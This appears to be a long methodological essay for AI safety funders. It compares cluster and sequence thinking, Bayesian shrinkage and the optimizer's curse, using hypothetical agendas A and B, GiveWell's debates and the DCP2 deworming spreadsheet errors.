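Suppose a sequence thinker lowers A's estimate by 20%, from 0.5 to 0.4 basis points, because the chain may omit steps. They halve B's estimate for the same reason, making a larger cut because less is known about B, and then reduce the result by a quarter because experts doubt B will work. That leaves 2.4 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.9 basis points for B. B is still more than twice as cost-effective as A, so they fund B.

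A cluster thinker could instead score each perspective. A perspective with low robustness can contribute at most one point, and a moderately robust one at most three. Karnofsky gives no scoring formula, so this is only one simple way to do it, and the points, like all the numbers for A and B, are assumed for this example.

| Perspective | Robustness | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|
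| Chain estimate | Low | 0 | 1 |
| Results of similar agendas | Moderate | 2 | 0 |
| Opinion of expert reviewers | Moderate | 2 | 0 |
| Shortage of other funders | Moderate | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 4 | 3 |

The money now goes to A by a narrow margin. If someone raised B's chance of a new result from 1% to 10% without any new evidence, B's estimate would grow tenfold and the sequence thinker would become much more confident in B, but the cluster thinker's scores would stay the same. If B's researchers instead completed a pilot that left the estimate at 2.4 basis points but made it moderately robust, the sequence thinker would have little reason to change anything. The cluster thinker could raise the chain estimate's score from one point to three, putting B ahead by five points to four.

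### The case for a cap

**One bad input can make a chain's final estimate badly wrong.** Karnofsky cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. The argument has ten premises, and Hanson gives each a probability of 50–80%, so the chance that all ten hold is between 0.1% and 11%. If the probability of one premise is really 1 in 100,000, that estimate is too high by a factor of at least 50,000. The same happens if Hanson has left out an equally unlikely eleventh premise.

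A well-known AI forecast shows that good work can still go wrong in this way. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would reach human level. She compared the computing power it would need with how fast developers were gaining access to more. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls her premises impressively correct and her conclusion about twenty years too late. One likely explanation is that she underestimated a single input, how fast algorithms were improving. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compares several people's inputs to the same model and finds that much of the difference in their results comes from one input, how long spending on computing takes to double.

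The forecast supports Karnofsky's point about fragility more strongly than it supports his remedy. In 2020 most people thought human-level AI was far away, so giving more weight to conventional opinion would probably have moved the forecast date even later.

Karnofsky expects errors in a chain to make unusual actions look too good, because people overestimate probabilities and forget necessary steps. But they can also forget benefits. In *tlevin's Quick takes* (2025), a forum user who had helped allocate Open Philanthropy's money for AI governance described a recurring disagreement at an effective altruism conference. People kept asking whether a particular policy or technical win would matter without a further, harder one. tlevin thought the harder win might well fail, but could describe ways the easier one would matter a great deal if it did.

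tlevin saw this as cluster thinking against sequence thinking. But a sequence thinker can add the extra route to the model, so the disagreement is partly about what the model should contain. The more plausible complaint is that people who reason in chains often stop at a short one and treat every step as necessary, though the evidence for that is anecdotal.

The chain for B has this fault because it gives no credit for partial success. Suppose B also has a 10% chance of yielding a smaller tool that nobody else would have built and that would remove 5% of the failure mode. With the other inputs unchanged, this route adds 10% × 60% × 10% × 50% × 5% = 0.015%, or 1.5 basis points, and raises B's total from 2.4 to 3.9. A funder might cap the chain estimate because it may omit something, but what it omits could favour either agenda.

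**Successful forecasters combine models.** Karnofsky draws on the political scientist Philip Tetlock's distinction between "foxes", who use many ideas and forecast better, and "hedgehogs", who use one big idea. The statistician Nate Silver adds that foxes worry when their forecasts differ radically from everyone else's.

Research on economic forecasting also favours combining models. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reviews evidence that combined forecasts can do well against single models, and that the best weights often depend little or not at all on the models' past performance. *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that, over fifty years of research, simple averages have repeatedly beaten sophisticated weighting schemes, partly because estimating the weights introduces errors.

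This is good evidence against relying on one model, but it doesn't show that a funder should use a cap. A simple average has no cap, so if one model puts a project's value at 1 unit and another at 10,000, the average is about 5,000 and the extreme model determines the result. A forecaster has to add another rule, such as discarding outliers, to prevent that. Economic forecasters also learn within months how accurate they were, while a funder of A and B may never find out.

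**People with impaired judgement need a limit on what an argument can justify.** Someone drunk on a high ledge may think of an argument that jumping has a high expected value. They should not try to correct the argument for their drunkenness, because they would be using the same impaired judgement. It is safer to follow a rule that no clever argument can justify jumping. Karnofsky thinks a milder version of this applies to nearly everyone who considers a strange and consequential action, although he accepts that the comparison weakens as a person's judgement improves.

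Many arguments in AI safety are hard to refute on the spot. In *leogao's shortform*, leogao recalls defending a position so well prepared that nobody could find a hole in it. The listeners remained unconvinced, which puzzled leogao until the position turned out to be wrong and their heuristics right. This is only one recollection, and listeners who are never convinced by anything would have done just as well. But it shows why a funder can reasonably give an argument little weight even without finding a mistake in it.

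Karnofsky extends the argument to actions that do clear harm now for a speculative benefit later. He argues that the worse the immediate harm, the more robust the case for the benefit should be, and that a larger claimed benefit cannot make up for a weak case. A funder could apply this to an agenda that requires researchers to build a dangerous capability to study it.

Karnofsky expects most of a donation's impact to come from effects the donor never listed. He thinks expert opinion and ordinary moral rules are often good guides to these effects, because they reflect experience that nobody has modeled. He compares a newcomer to a field with an amateur stock trader. However convincing the trader's reasons for buying a share seem, professionals have probably already thought of them, so the expected profit is roughly zero.

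AI progress is a difficult test for this argument because what seemed normal has been a poor guide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Some were superforecasters, who have excellent records across many subjects, and others were specialists. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters. Language models scored much higher on tests of mathematics and general knowledge than the forecasters had predicted.

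A cluster thinker can respond by rating conventional opinion as less robust in AI than in, say, public health. That keeps the method but gives less protection, because estimates built on a chain of assumptions are also unusually speculative in AI safety.

**Close calls encourage exploration.** Sequence thinking tends to make one option look far better than the rest, so people act on it and stop looking. Cluster thinking makes most uncertain decisions look close, so a little more evidence could change the answer. Karnofsky expected this argument to persuade the fewest readers. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, strengthened it in a comment on the GiveWell essay, where he argued that when two apparently important perspectives conflict, we probably have something to learn about one of them. In the case of A and B, the experts disagree with the chain estimate about B, so the funder could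 ask them which input they think is too high.

A good sequence thinker would also look for useful evidence, and could estimate what it was worth, so the difference is one of habit. Karnofsky complains that sequence thinkers tend to debate the inputs that dominate the model, such as the value of colonising space, even though these are often the inputs they can learn least about.

### The case for sequence thinking

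On balance, Karnofsky thinks the world needs additional sequence thinking more than additional cluster thinking. He believes that people in effective altruism pay too little attention to what is normal and that most other people pay far too much.

One reason is that sequence thinking produces new ideas. Someone who temporarily sets aside conventional wisdom can follow an argument to an unexpected conclusion. Karnofsky admits that he first dismissed several such arguments as naive, including some about which global catastrophic risks were most worrying. He later learned that their proponents had investigated the inputs more thoroughly than he had realised. A funder who relied only on precedent would have been slow to take AI risk seriously.

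Sequence thinking is also easier to discuss, because colleagues can dispute a single input. Karnofsky thinks GiveWell's calculations have probably done more good by making its staff examine and debate their views than by showing that some charities were more cost-effective than others.

Putting everything in one unit counteracts scope neglect, the tendency to care roughly as much about a small problem as about a large one. Reviewers may call both A and B "high impact" even though B addresses three times as much of the risk. The multiplication makes that difference hard to overlook.

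Karnofsky also believes that sequence thinking eventually leads to deeper understanding. His impression from people he has worked with is that those who rely on it often ask naive questions about a new subject but keep improving with study, while those who rely on cluster thinking tend to have reasonable opinions early on and then improve less. He offers no systematic evidence for this, but it fits how the two styles work, since precedents help less in unfamiliar situations, where a person who understands the causes can still make predictions.

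Because of these strengths, he uses sequence thinking to generate, investigate and discuss ideas, and cluster thinking to make the final choice among the options. He makes an exception for a promising new idea that is probably flawed in its current form. It can be worth supporting if the support helps people test and improve it and does not displace a better bet of the same kind. For example, GiveWell based its first recommendations on over-optimistic estimates of the cost of saving a life, but acting on them helped GiveWell attract attention and improve its methods. The same reasoning could justify a small grant to B from a funder who prefers A. A large funder can make several such bets at once, as in worldview diversification.

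The two styles agree when a calculation is robust enough. An engineer who works out whether a bridge will hold does not need to weigh the result against what seems normal, because the calculation is far more reliable than any other perspective. Expert opinion and past trends are uncertain too, so a robust enough calculation outweighs them even in cluster thinking. Researchers can make an AI safety estimate more robust by replacing its guesses with measurements. A's estimate, which extrapolates from earlier results, is already more robust than B's.

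### Objections to the cap

The most practical objection to cluster thinking is that nobody can see how much weight each argument gets. Helen Toner, commenting on the GiveWell essay, observed that a sophisticated cluster thinker can look just like someone who is rationalising, because both produce another reason when a critic refutes one. Karnofsky agreed that he often mistakes each for the other. Beckstead was more worried about his own rationalising. A person with ten arguments can lose one and feel that the other nine are enough, so he recommended re-examining the rest whenever one is seriously weakened.

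It helps to write down how much weight each argument gets. In 2023 tlevin was choosing between a job at Open Philanthropy, law school and finishing a master's degree, and kept a spreadsheet of every argument with a score for each option. The point that more study would delay full-time work scored 10 for the job, 0 for law school and 3 for the master's. The usefulness of legal knowledge for policy work scored 5 for law school and nothing for the others. tlevin did not treat the totals as the answer, but the spreadsheet reduced the pull of whatever argument had come up most recently and made it obvious when a new adviser was repeating an old one.

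Perspectives often overlap, so the same consideration can be counted more than once. In the scores for A and B, the shortage of other funders gave B two points, but the chain's third factor already accounts for other funders. Without the duplicate, A leads by four points to one, and would still lead by four to three if the pilot succeeded. A's four points may also include a duplicate, if the reviewers prefer A only because similar agendas have done well.

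Owen Cotton-Barratt raised the general form of this problem in the same comments. If an analyst has two models and adds a slight variation of one of them, the combined result can change a lot even though the analyst has learned little. Another commenter, Colin Rust, gave a formula that accounts for correlation between models, and Karnofsky accepted that tracking their dependence was probably the best solution. But a funder using the formula would also have to guess how strongly each pair of perspectives is correlated. Asking where each reviewer's opinion came from is likely to help more in practice.

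A cap can also hide real differences of scale. Robert Wiblin imagined a cluster thinker who believes that only the solar system exists. This person gives a space charity 5 out of 5 for potential impact but still prefers another charity. Scientists then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger. The space charity already has the top score, so the decision doesn't change. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking improves the typical decision but may lower the average result, because its mistakes are concentrated in the cases that matter most. This worry applies to B, because the best tenth of its simulated runs accounts for about two thirds of its average value.

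Karnofsky argued that cluster thinking improves the average result as well as the typical one, since jumping off the ledge is a bad choice on average too. He would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10/*N* chance of saving *N* lives, however large *N* is. But he would not pay in Pascal's mugging, a problem in which a stranger merely claims to be able to provide an astronomically large benefit in exchange for a small payment. Someone might feel too unsure of such a claim to assign it a probability below one in a million, multiply one in a million by the 10⁵⁰ lives promised, and conclude that the payment is worth 10⁴⁴ lives. Karnofsky objected that this reasoning turns confusion about a probability into near-certainty about what to do.

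Karnofsky's reply works best when the uncertain part of an argument is also the part that makes the impact look large, and less well when the difference in scale is well established. Suppose good evidence showed that B's failure mode accounts for three times as much risk as A's. The funder should count that difference in full and cap only B's chance of success, which is the doubtful input. A single "impact" score would combine the two inputs and hide which one is doubtful.

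Carl Shulman pointed out that enormous ratios often come from treating the options unequally. An analyst may count effects on future generations for one cause and leave them out for another. Counting the same kinds of benefit for both would remove many extreme ratios without a cap. Karnofsky agreed that this would bring estimates closer together, but thought that guesses about indirect effects could still outweigh everything else.

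### Could one Bayesian model include every perspective?

A sequence thinker might respond by building a larger model. Expert opinion, track records and the possibility of missing steps are all evidence, so a complete Bayesian model could include them and wouldn't need a separate cap on its weight. Karnofsky partly agrees. He regards both styles as rough approximations of an ideal way of combining beliefs, and he tried to show that this ideal would limit the weight of uncertain models without a separate cap.

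In his framework, every model of an action gives an estimate of its value. He asks what that estimate might become if he knew more and improved the model. If the improved estimate could fall anywhere in a wide range, the model is not robust. When he combines the models, he gives less weight to those with wider ranges, which is also the principle behind shrinkage. In his worked example, the most optimistic of three models had a mean of about 156 billion, but the combined mean was only 5,289. Making that model even more optimistic and less certain raised the combined mean only to 5,310. Greater robustness raised it to 11,674.

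This result depends on how he combines the models. His method treats them as estimates of the same quantity, so an imprecise estimate adds little to a precise one. Beckstead suggested treating the models as rival hypotheses instead, giving each a probability of being correct and averaging their estimates with those probabilities as weights. With even a 1% chance of being correct, the optimistic model would add about 1.56 billion to the average, and there would be no cap.

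Beckstead also found a case in which Karnofsky's formula looks wrong. One model estimates a value of 1,000 with a standard deviation of 10, and another estimates 10,000 with a standard deviation of 100. The formula gives about 1,089, although the second model assigns almost no probability to values near that. Karnofsky defended the answer by saying that the first model was far more certain. Cotton-Barratt argued, more convincingly, that when two confident models disagree that much, one of them is badly wrong. The analyst should look for the mistake before combining them.

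The choice of method can determine whether the funder prefers A or B. Suppose the record of similar agendas suggests B is worth 0.1 basis points per $10 million, the chain gives 2.4, and both give 0.5 for A. If the funder treats the two estimates of B as rivals, B is the better choice as long as the chain has at least about a 17% chance of being right (0.17 × 2.4 + 0.83 × 0.1 ≈ 0.5). If the funder treats them as two measurements of the same quantity and considers the chain much noisier, the combined estimate for B stays close to 0.1 and A is the better choice.

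Neither assumption quite holds here, because the chain and the track record are different views of the same agenda, and both leave things out. A Bayesian model can therefore include every perspective, but the funder still has to judge how they relate. The model makes that judgement explicit, which is valuable, but it also makes the result look more objective than it is.

GiveWell's work on water treatment shows how much the weights can matter, even with far better data than AI safety has. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) discusses a proposal to replace an arbitrary limit on the estimated benefit with an average of models that use direct and indirect evidence. Averaging seems clearly better in principle, but depending on the weights, it could lower GiveWell's earlier estimate by about 50% or raise it by about 40%. For one programme,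 the proposal gave three quarters of the weight to indirect evidence, which largely determined the result.

GiveWell still combines the two styles. In December 2023, its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* described best-guess estimates as the most important perspective in its decisions, to be weighed alongside expert opinion, track records and the qualities of the organisation. GiveWell acknowledged that it had no fully formed way to do this consistently across grants. It also doubted that simulations would solve the problem, since they capture uncertainty only about the inputs included in the model. A funder choosing between A and B will have the same difficulty with much less evidence, but can at least write down the perspectives and their caps before calculating either estimate, which makes it harder to choose caps that produce a preferred answer.

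## Correcting an estimate for noise and selection

A funder who ranks agendas by estimated value and funds the top one should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The usual correction is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the typical value for similar agendas and moves the noisiest estimates furthest. Shrinkage removes most of B's lead over A.

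### The optimizer's curse

Suppose two agendas are each worth 10 units, and a funder estimates each independently, with an equal chance of getting 5 or 15. Each estimate is right on average, but the funder picks the agenda with the higher estimate. That estimate is 15 unless both are 5, which happens a quarter of the time. The winning estimate therefore averages 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 5 = 12.5 units, although the chosen agenda is worth 10.

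Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. In their example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so that is how disappointed the chooser should expect to be. With 30 options the figure is about 2, according to Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. The disappointment is smaller when the options really do differ in value, because luck then has less influence on which one wins. (Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected their figures for that case after finding an error in their simulation, but the pattern remained.)

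The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse leads people to expect too much from their choice, though the choice itself may still be good. In the example with two agendas, the funder loses nothing by picking either one. But when some estimates are much noisier than others, the choice itself may also be bad.

In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities, half of them well evidenced and half speculative. The true effects had the same spread in both halves, with a standard deviation of 100 lives per $1 million. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the well-evidenced charities and 200 for the speculative ones. A speculative charity ranked first in 93% of runs, usually wrongly. Funding the top-ranked well-evidenced charity saved nearly twice as many lives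 as funding the top-ranked charity overall.

The simulation assumes that speculative charities are no better and no more varied than the rest. Someone who favours B would argue that this doesn't hold for research agendas, because ambitious ones range from worthless to transformative.

### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Karnofsky had made a related argument in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He criticized multiplying rough guesses together and giving to whichever charity has the highest product. Someone who does this gives no credit for good evidence. If they could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but had made a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives, they would fund the research instead of saving the child. If donors gave this way, charities would also have a reason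 to disclose little about their work, since the details might lower an attractive theoretical estimate.

Most people would rather eat at a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars than at one with three reviews averaging 5. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, accounted for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones to each beer, all at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13, or about 3.97, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.88.

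The philosopher Toby Ord replied that this is an objection to raw estimates, not to maximising expected value, because a correctly calculated expected value already includes the adjustment. Ord is right in principle. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky. He answered that expected value can be a sound goal but a poor working method, because the correct calculation is often too hard. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could usually make the adjustment with an explicit formula.

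### The shrinkage formula

The formula combines two pieces of information. One is the prior, a distribution describing what the funder would believe about an agenda before seeing its estimate. Suppose the true value *t* has a normal prior with mean μ and variance τ². The other is the estimate *m*, which equals *t* plus a normal error with mean zero and variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of *t* given *m* is proportional to the product of the two densities:

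exp[−(t − μ)² / 2τ²] × exp[−(m − t)² / 2σ²]

Expanding the squares and collecting the terms in *t* gives another normal distribution. Its mean is an average of μ and *m*, weighted by 1/τ² and 1/σ². Multiplying the top and bottom of that average by τ²σ² gives:

posterior mean = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

The remaining variance is w × σ². A precise estimate has a w close to 1 and hardly moves, while a very noisy one has a w close to 0 and ends up near the prior mean. Amodei's example, in the derivation GiveWell published, uses men's heights, with a mean of 69 inches and a standard deviation of 3. If an instrument whose error has a standard deviation of 30 inches measures two men at 100 and 20 inches, the best estimates of their heights are 69.3 and 68.5 inches.

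The ratio of the two variances determines w, so a large error alone doesn't justify a large correction. If estimates for speculative agendas have errors four times as large as those for ordinary agendas, but the true values of speculative agendas are also four times as spread out, w is the same for both.

### A and B after the correction

The chain estimates for A and B are products, so their errors multiply. An analyst is more likely to be wrong by a factor of three than by a fixed number of basis points, so the formula works better on the logarithms of the estimates. On a log10 scale, a standard deviation of 0.3 corresponds to a factor of about 2, 0.5 to a factor of about 3, and 1.0 to a factor of 10.

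Suppose, again hypothetically, that a typical agenda removes 0.25 basis points of risk per $10 million, and that the prior has a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two thirds of agendas fall between 0.08 and 0.8 basis points. Suppose also that the errors have standard deviations of 0.3 for A and 1.0 for B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate (basis points per $10 million) | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Multiple of a typical agenda | 2.0 | 9.6 |
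| log10 of that multiple | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Weight on the estimate (w) | 0.25 / 0.34 = 0.74 | 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20 |
| Corrected log10 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Corrected median multiple | 1.66 | 1.57 |
| Corrected mean multiple | 1.98 | 2.67 |
| Corrected mean (basis points per $10 million) | 0.50 | 0.67 |

B's lead falls from 4.8 times to about 1.35 times on the mean, and on the median A is slightly ahead.

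Like a cluster thinker's cap, shrinkage limits the influence of a large estimate, but it does so gradually. If someone raised B's raw estimate tenfold without new evidence, its corrected mean would rise by only 58%, because 10 to the power 0.2 is 1.58. Shrinkage also gives more weight to better evidence. If a pilot study left B's estimate at 2.4 but halved its error to 0.5, the corrected mean would rise from 0.67 to 1.08 basis points.

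### The mean and the median

The corrected value of each agenda is a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail on the right. B could turn out to be worth many times its median, but it can't lose more than the whole of it, so the mean is higher than the median. *Making better estimates with scarce information* includes the formula:

mean = median × e^(s²/2)

Here s is the standard deviation in natural logarithms, which is 2.303 times the log10 figure. After the correction, the log10 standard deviations are 0.26 for A and 0.45 for B, so the mean is 19% above the median for A and 70% above it for B.

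A risk-neutral funder, who considers two basis points exactly twice as good as one, needs the mean. A funder who backed 100 agendas like B should expect to remove about 67 basis points in total, but the medians add up to only 39. The median is useful for predicting which agenda will do better, though here A does better only about 52% of the time.

The means also show how little the funder has learned about B. An agenda drawn at random from this prior is worth 1.94 times the typical one on average, because a few excellent agendas pull up the mean. A's estimate is fairly reliable and puts A close to that mean. If B's estimate were worthless, B's mean would still be 1.94, only 2% below A's. So a large part of B's corrected value comes from the chance that any little-understood agenda is excellent, rather than from what the funder knows about B.

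### Where the prior and the error size come from

Companies that run many experiments can estimate both from data. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for Meta, which tests product changes on random groups of users and launches those that look best. The method bases its prior on past experiments and adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment so that a wrong prior does less damage. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on improving the instructions given to AI models, uses the formula above to correct a cumulative gain of 29.4%. It estimates the size of the errors and the spread of the true effects from the experiments.

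Safety funders have no such record. Even the typical value is a guess, and it depends on the comparison class. B could belong with all AI safety agendas, with speculative ones, or with ambitious research projects in any field. *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* (Dickens 2016) starts from a prior and updates it on each estimate, with better evidence moving it further. In *On Priors*, Dickens defines the prior as the distribution of value for a randomly chosen intervention. Applying this definition still requires deciding which interventions to include.

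The funder can start from the simulations when choosing the error sizes. The simulated values had standard deviations, in log10 units, of about 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B. Without the shared doubt about the probability of catastrophe, these fall to about 0.36 and 0.66. If the funder used these smaller figures as the errors, B's corrected estimate would be 1.75 times A's. Compared with these figures, the stipulated error is smaller for A because of its researchers' record, and larger for B because its chain may omit steps.

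Gregory Lewis suggested a better check in *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally* (2014). Two people estimate the same set of agendas without consulting each other, and the funder calculates the correlation between the logarithms of their estimates. If their errors are independent and about equally large, that correlation equals w. People in a small field share assumptions, so their errors are correlated and the check overestimates w.

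The correction also depends on the shape of the errors. Amodei describes the error as a multiplier with a mean of one but uses a distribution with a median of one and a higher mean. The table uses the same formula, so it treats each estimate as equally likely to be too high or too low. If the estimates were instead right on average, most would be too low and a few would be far too high. The corrected means would then be 0.59 basis points for A and 1.13 for B, making B's about 1.9 times A's.

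An unusually high estimate can be a sign of a large error. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cited a 2012 result by Denrell and Liu that, when reliability varies enough among candidates, those with the highest measured performance don't have the highest expected ability. The commenter worried that this applies to comparisons between AI safety research and cash transfers to poor people. It also applies to comparisons within AI safety if the funder can't tell which estimates are noisy.

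### Very large values

A lognormal prior makes enormous values very rare, and that may be wrong. Ord objected that even global health programmes don't follow a lognormal distribution exactly, because some do harm and others save so much money that their cost-effectiveness has no upper limit. According to titotal, the optimizer's curse is weaker when the true values have heavy tails, because the best option is then more likely to be exceptional, but worse when the errors have heavy tails.

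If one agenda in ten comes from a much more varied group, with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 0.5, A's corrected mean barely changes from 0.50 basis points, but B's rises from 0.67 to about 1.2. B's corrected mean is then 2.4 times A's, and the whole increase comes from an assumption about agendas in general.

Karnofsky used the correction to dismiss extravagant claims. He assumed a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of X whose error has a standard deviation of X. The corrected value is X / (X² + 1), so an estimate of 10 is corrected to about 0.1 and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01. Lewis objected that a higher estimate implausibly leads to a lower expected value. This result depends on Karnofsky's assumption that the error grows in proportion to the estimate.

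Using a log scale doesn't fully avoid the problem. Suppose new evidence suggests that B might work much better than anyone thought. The funder doubles its estimate to about 5 basis points and, because the range of possible results is now wider, raises the error from 1.0 to 1.5. B's corrected mean then falls from 0.67 to 0.61, even though the new evidence was favorable.

This happens because the formula treats all uncertainty about B as error in the estimate, when some of it is uncertainty about how well B will turn out. A funder can often avoid the problem by correcting only the doubtful input instead of the whole product. For B, the funder would correct the 1% chance of a new result against the success rate of other ambitious research, and keep the estimated share of risk from the failure mode B addresses unchanged.

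### How much the prior decides

The choice of prior can reverse the ranking of A and B. With the same estimates and errors, the corrected means are:

| Standard deviation of the prior (log10) | A (basis points) | B (basis points) | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.35 |
| 1.0 | 0.59 | 2.9 | 5.0 |

In the last row, B's corrected mean is higher than its raw estimate of 2.4, because the long right tail raises it more than shrinkage lowers it. The comparison class matters just as much. If the funder thinks speculative agendas are typically worth half as much as others, B's corrected mean falls from 0.67 to 0.38, and A ranks above B. The prior gets 80% of the weight in B's correction, so small changes to it have large effects.

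The same thing can happen in global health. David Barry, commenting on Karnofsky's essay, started from an estimate that a charity treating a parasitic disease saves a life for $100, and assumed the charity was among the best 5% in the area. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one spends about $4,500 per life saved, compared with $260 if they differ by a factor of ten.

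A prior can also enter without the analyst noticing. Lewis took an old GiveWell estimate that malaria nets cost $45 per year of healthy life, converted it to 2,222 healthy years per $100,000, and multiplied the logarithm by 0.9, which gave a corrected cost of $97 per healthy year. But multiplying a logarithm by 0.9 pulls it towards zero, and a logarithm of zero here corresponds to one healthy year per $100,000, so his choice of unit determined the prior. If he had counted healthy years per $1 million, the same method would have given $122.

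Lewis also calculated how good a very speculative AI charity would have to look to beat malaria nets, giving its estimate a weight of 0.1. The answer was more than 10²⁵ healthy years per dollar, and in the other unit it would be about 10³³. Lewis warned that people could use their choice of reliability to disguise existing prejudices, but the typical value needs just as much scrutiny.

Christian Smith, who had been responsible for GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, rejects the general use of these corrections in *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He accepts that the curse is serious and shrinkage works well for an organisation with plenty of data on past estimates and measured results. Without such data, he argues, the correction replaces a hard problem with one that only looks simpler, because a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution. He recommends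 using several models, funding work that gives quick feedback and learning more about the subject.

Smith is right that an invented prior can't make B's value precise, but a funder who skips the correction and accepts 2.4 basis points at face value is still setting w to 1. That is correct only if the estimate has no error or the values of agendas vary without limit, and neither is believable. Karnofsky made a similar point against people who claim to have no prior, since anyone who has seen a few projects succeed or fail knows something about what to expect. The correction is most useful for testing whether a ranking holds across a range of reasonable priors, and B's lead of 4.8 times does not.

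Few funders formally correct for the curse. According to titotal, GiveWell doesn't explicitly adjust for it, partly because the inputs are so hard to estimate, and thinks that its scrutiny of each programme already reduces the problem. However, GiveWell does multiply the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. Alexander Berger commented on the same post that the curse is also an issue for Coefficient Giving, and is one reason he still likes dividing its money among different worldviews.

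### A procedure for a list of unequal estimates

1. Express every estimate as marginal value in the same unit and for the same amount of money, then take logarithms. An agenda that might do net harm has no logarithm, so keep its possible harms separate.
2. Decide on the comparison class, its typical value and its spread before looking at the ranking. If only promising agendas reach the list, the prior should describe promising agendas.
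3. Give each estimate an error size. Start from the spread of its simulation, remove inputs that affect the whole list equally, and add something for steps the model may omit. Ask a second person to estimate a few of the agendas independently as a check.
4. Look for discounts that are already in an estimate, like GiveWell's 0.13, so as not to correct twice for the same weakness.
5. Calculate w and the corrected median and mean for each agenda. No further penalty for a long list is necessary, because a suitable prior already allows for selection. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised experiments, finds that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to pick the best option or to estimate its value. If all the errors are equally large, shrinkage leaves the order unchanged and matters only for comparing the winner with a funding bar.
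6. Rank the agendas by the mean, and show the median and the raw estimate beside it.
7. Repeat the calculation with a narrower prior, a wider one and a different typical value. If the same agenda stays on top, the noise in the estimates is not a good reason to reject it. If the order changes, as it does for A and B, look for evidence that would shrink the largest error among the leading agendas before relying on the ranking.

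## Finding errors in a model's structure and data

Shrinkage allows for random error, but not for mistakes such as a misread table or an omitted step. A reviewer has to find those one at a time. Even careful teams make them, and their effects are often larger than the 4.8-fold gap between agendas A and B.

### Arithmetic and data

In 2006 the Disease Control Priorities Project, whose members included the World Bank and the World Health Organization, published a comparison of health programmes. It estimated that treating children for intestinal worms cost $3.41 per year of healthy life, the second-best result on the list. Charity evaluators, including GiveWell, cited the figure. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (2011) traces it to a spreadsheet with five errors. Correcting them raises the cost to $326.43, almost a hundred times as much.

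Nearly all of the estimated benefit came from one symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. Three mistakes inflated it, as the figures for Latin American children show:

- The source table counted children at risk of the impairment. The analysts assumed that all of them had it, when only about 5% did.
- The table implied 45,060 children at risk per million. The analysts applied that number to a group of only 208,530.
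- The official list of disability weights had two entries swapped. The impairment therefore had a weight of 0.463, not far below the 0.6 for blindness, when the right weight was 0.024.

Together these mistakes overstated the burden of this one symptom by a factor of about 1,850. A simple multiplication would have revealed the problem. If 22% of the region's 110 million children aged 5 to 14 had a condition with a weight of 0.463, they would lose 11.2 million years of healthy life annually. The official figure for all roundworm symptoms in that group was 31,000 years, and the worldwide figure was 915,000.

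The chapter had 18 authors, yet apparently nobody noticed anything wrong for five years. GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates* suggests that specialists can't easily compare a cost per healthy year with what they know about a disease, and seldom have time to check a spreadsheet in detail. An error in an aid estimate also causes no visible failure. Both explanations apply even more strongly to estimates of AI risk reduction in basis points.

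GiveWell became suspicious partly because a volunteer, Jonah Sinick, used the chapter's references to make a separate estimate and got a much higher cost. But reviewers make mistakes too. When GiveWell first wrote to the spreadsheet's creator, it had found only four of the five errors and had miscalculated the long-term effects. GiveWell (2013) later published an outside reader's account of finding a couple more spreadsheet errors, including another in the deworming source.

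GiveWell concluded that it should put little weight on calculations it could not inspect and give even transparent estimates only a limited role. Commenters accepted the first conclusion more readily than the second. Will Crouch argued that if simple checks could improve an estimate this much, funders should pay for more of them. Nick Beckstead still thought there was a 70% chance that another highly rated estimate from the same project would contain no simple error of tenfold or more. Crouch's argument seems right for AI safety, where a few hours of checking cost very little compared with a $10 million grant.

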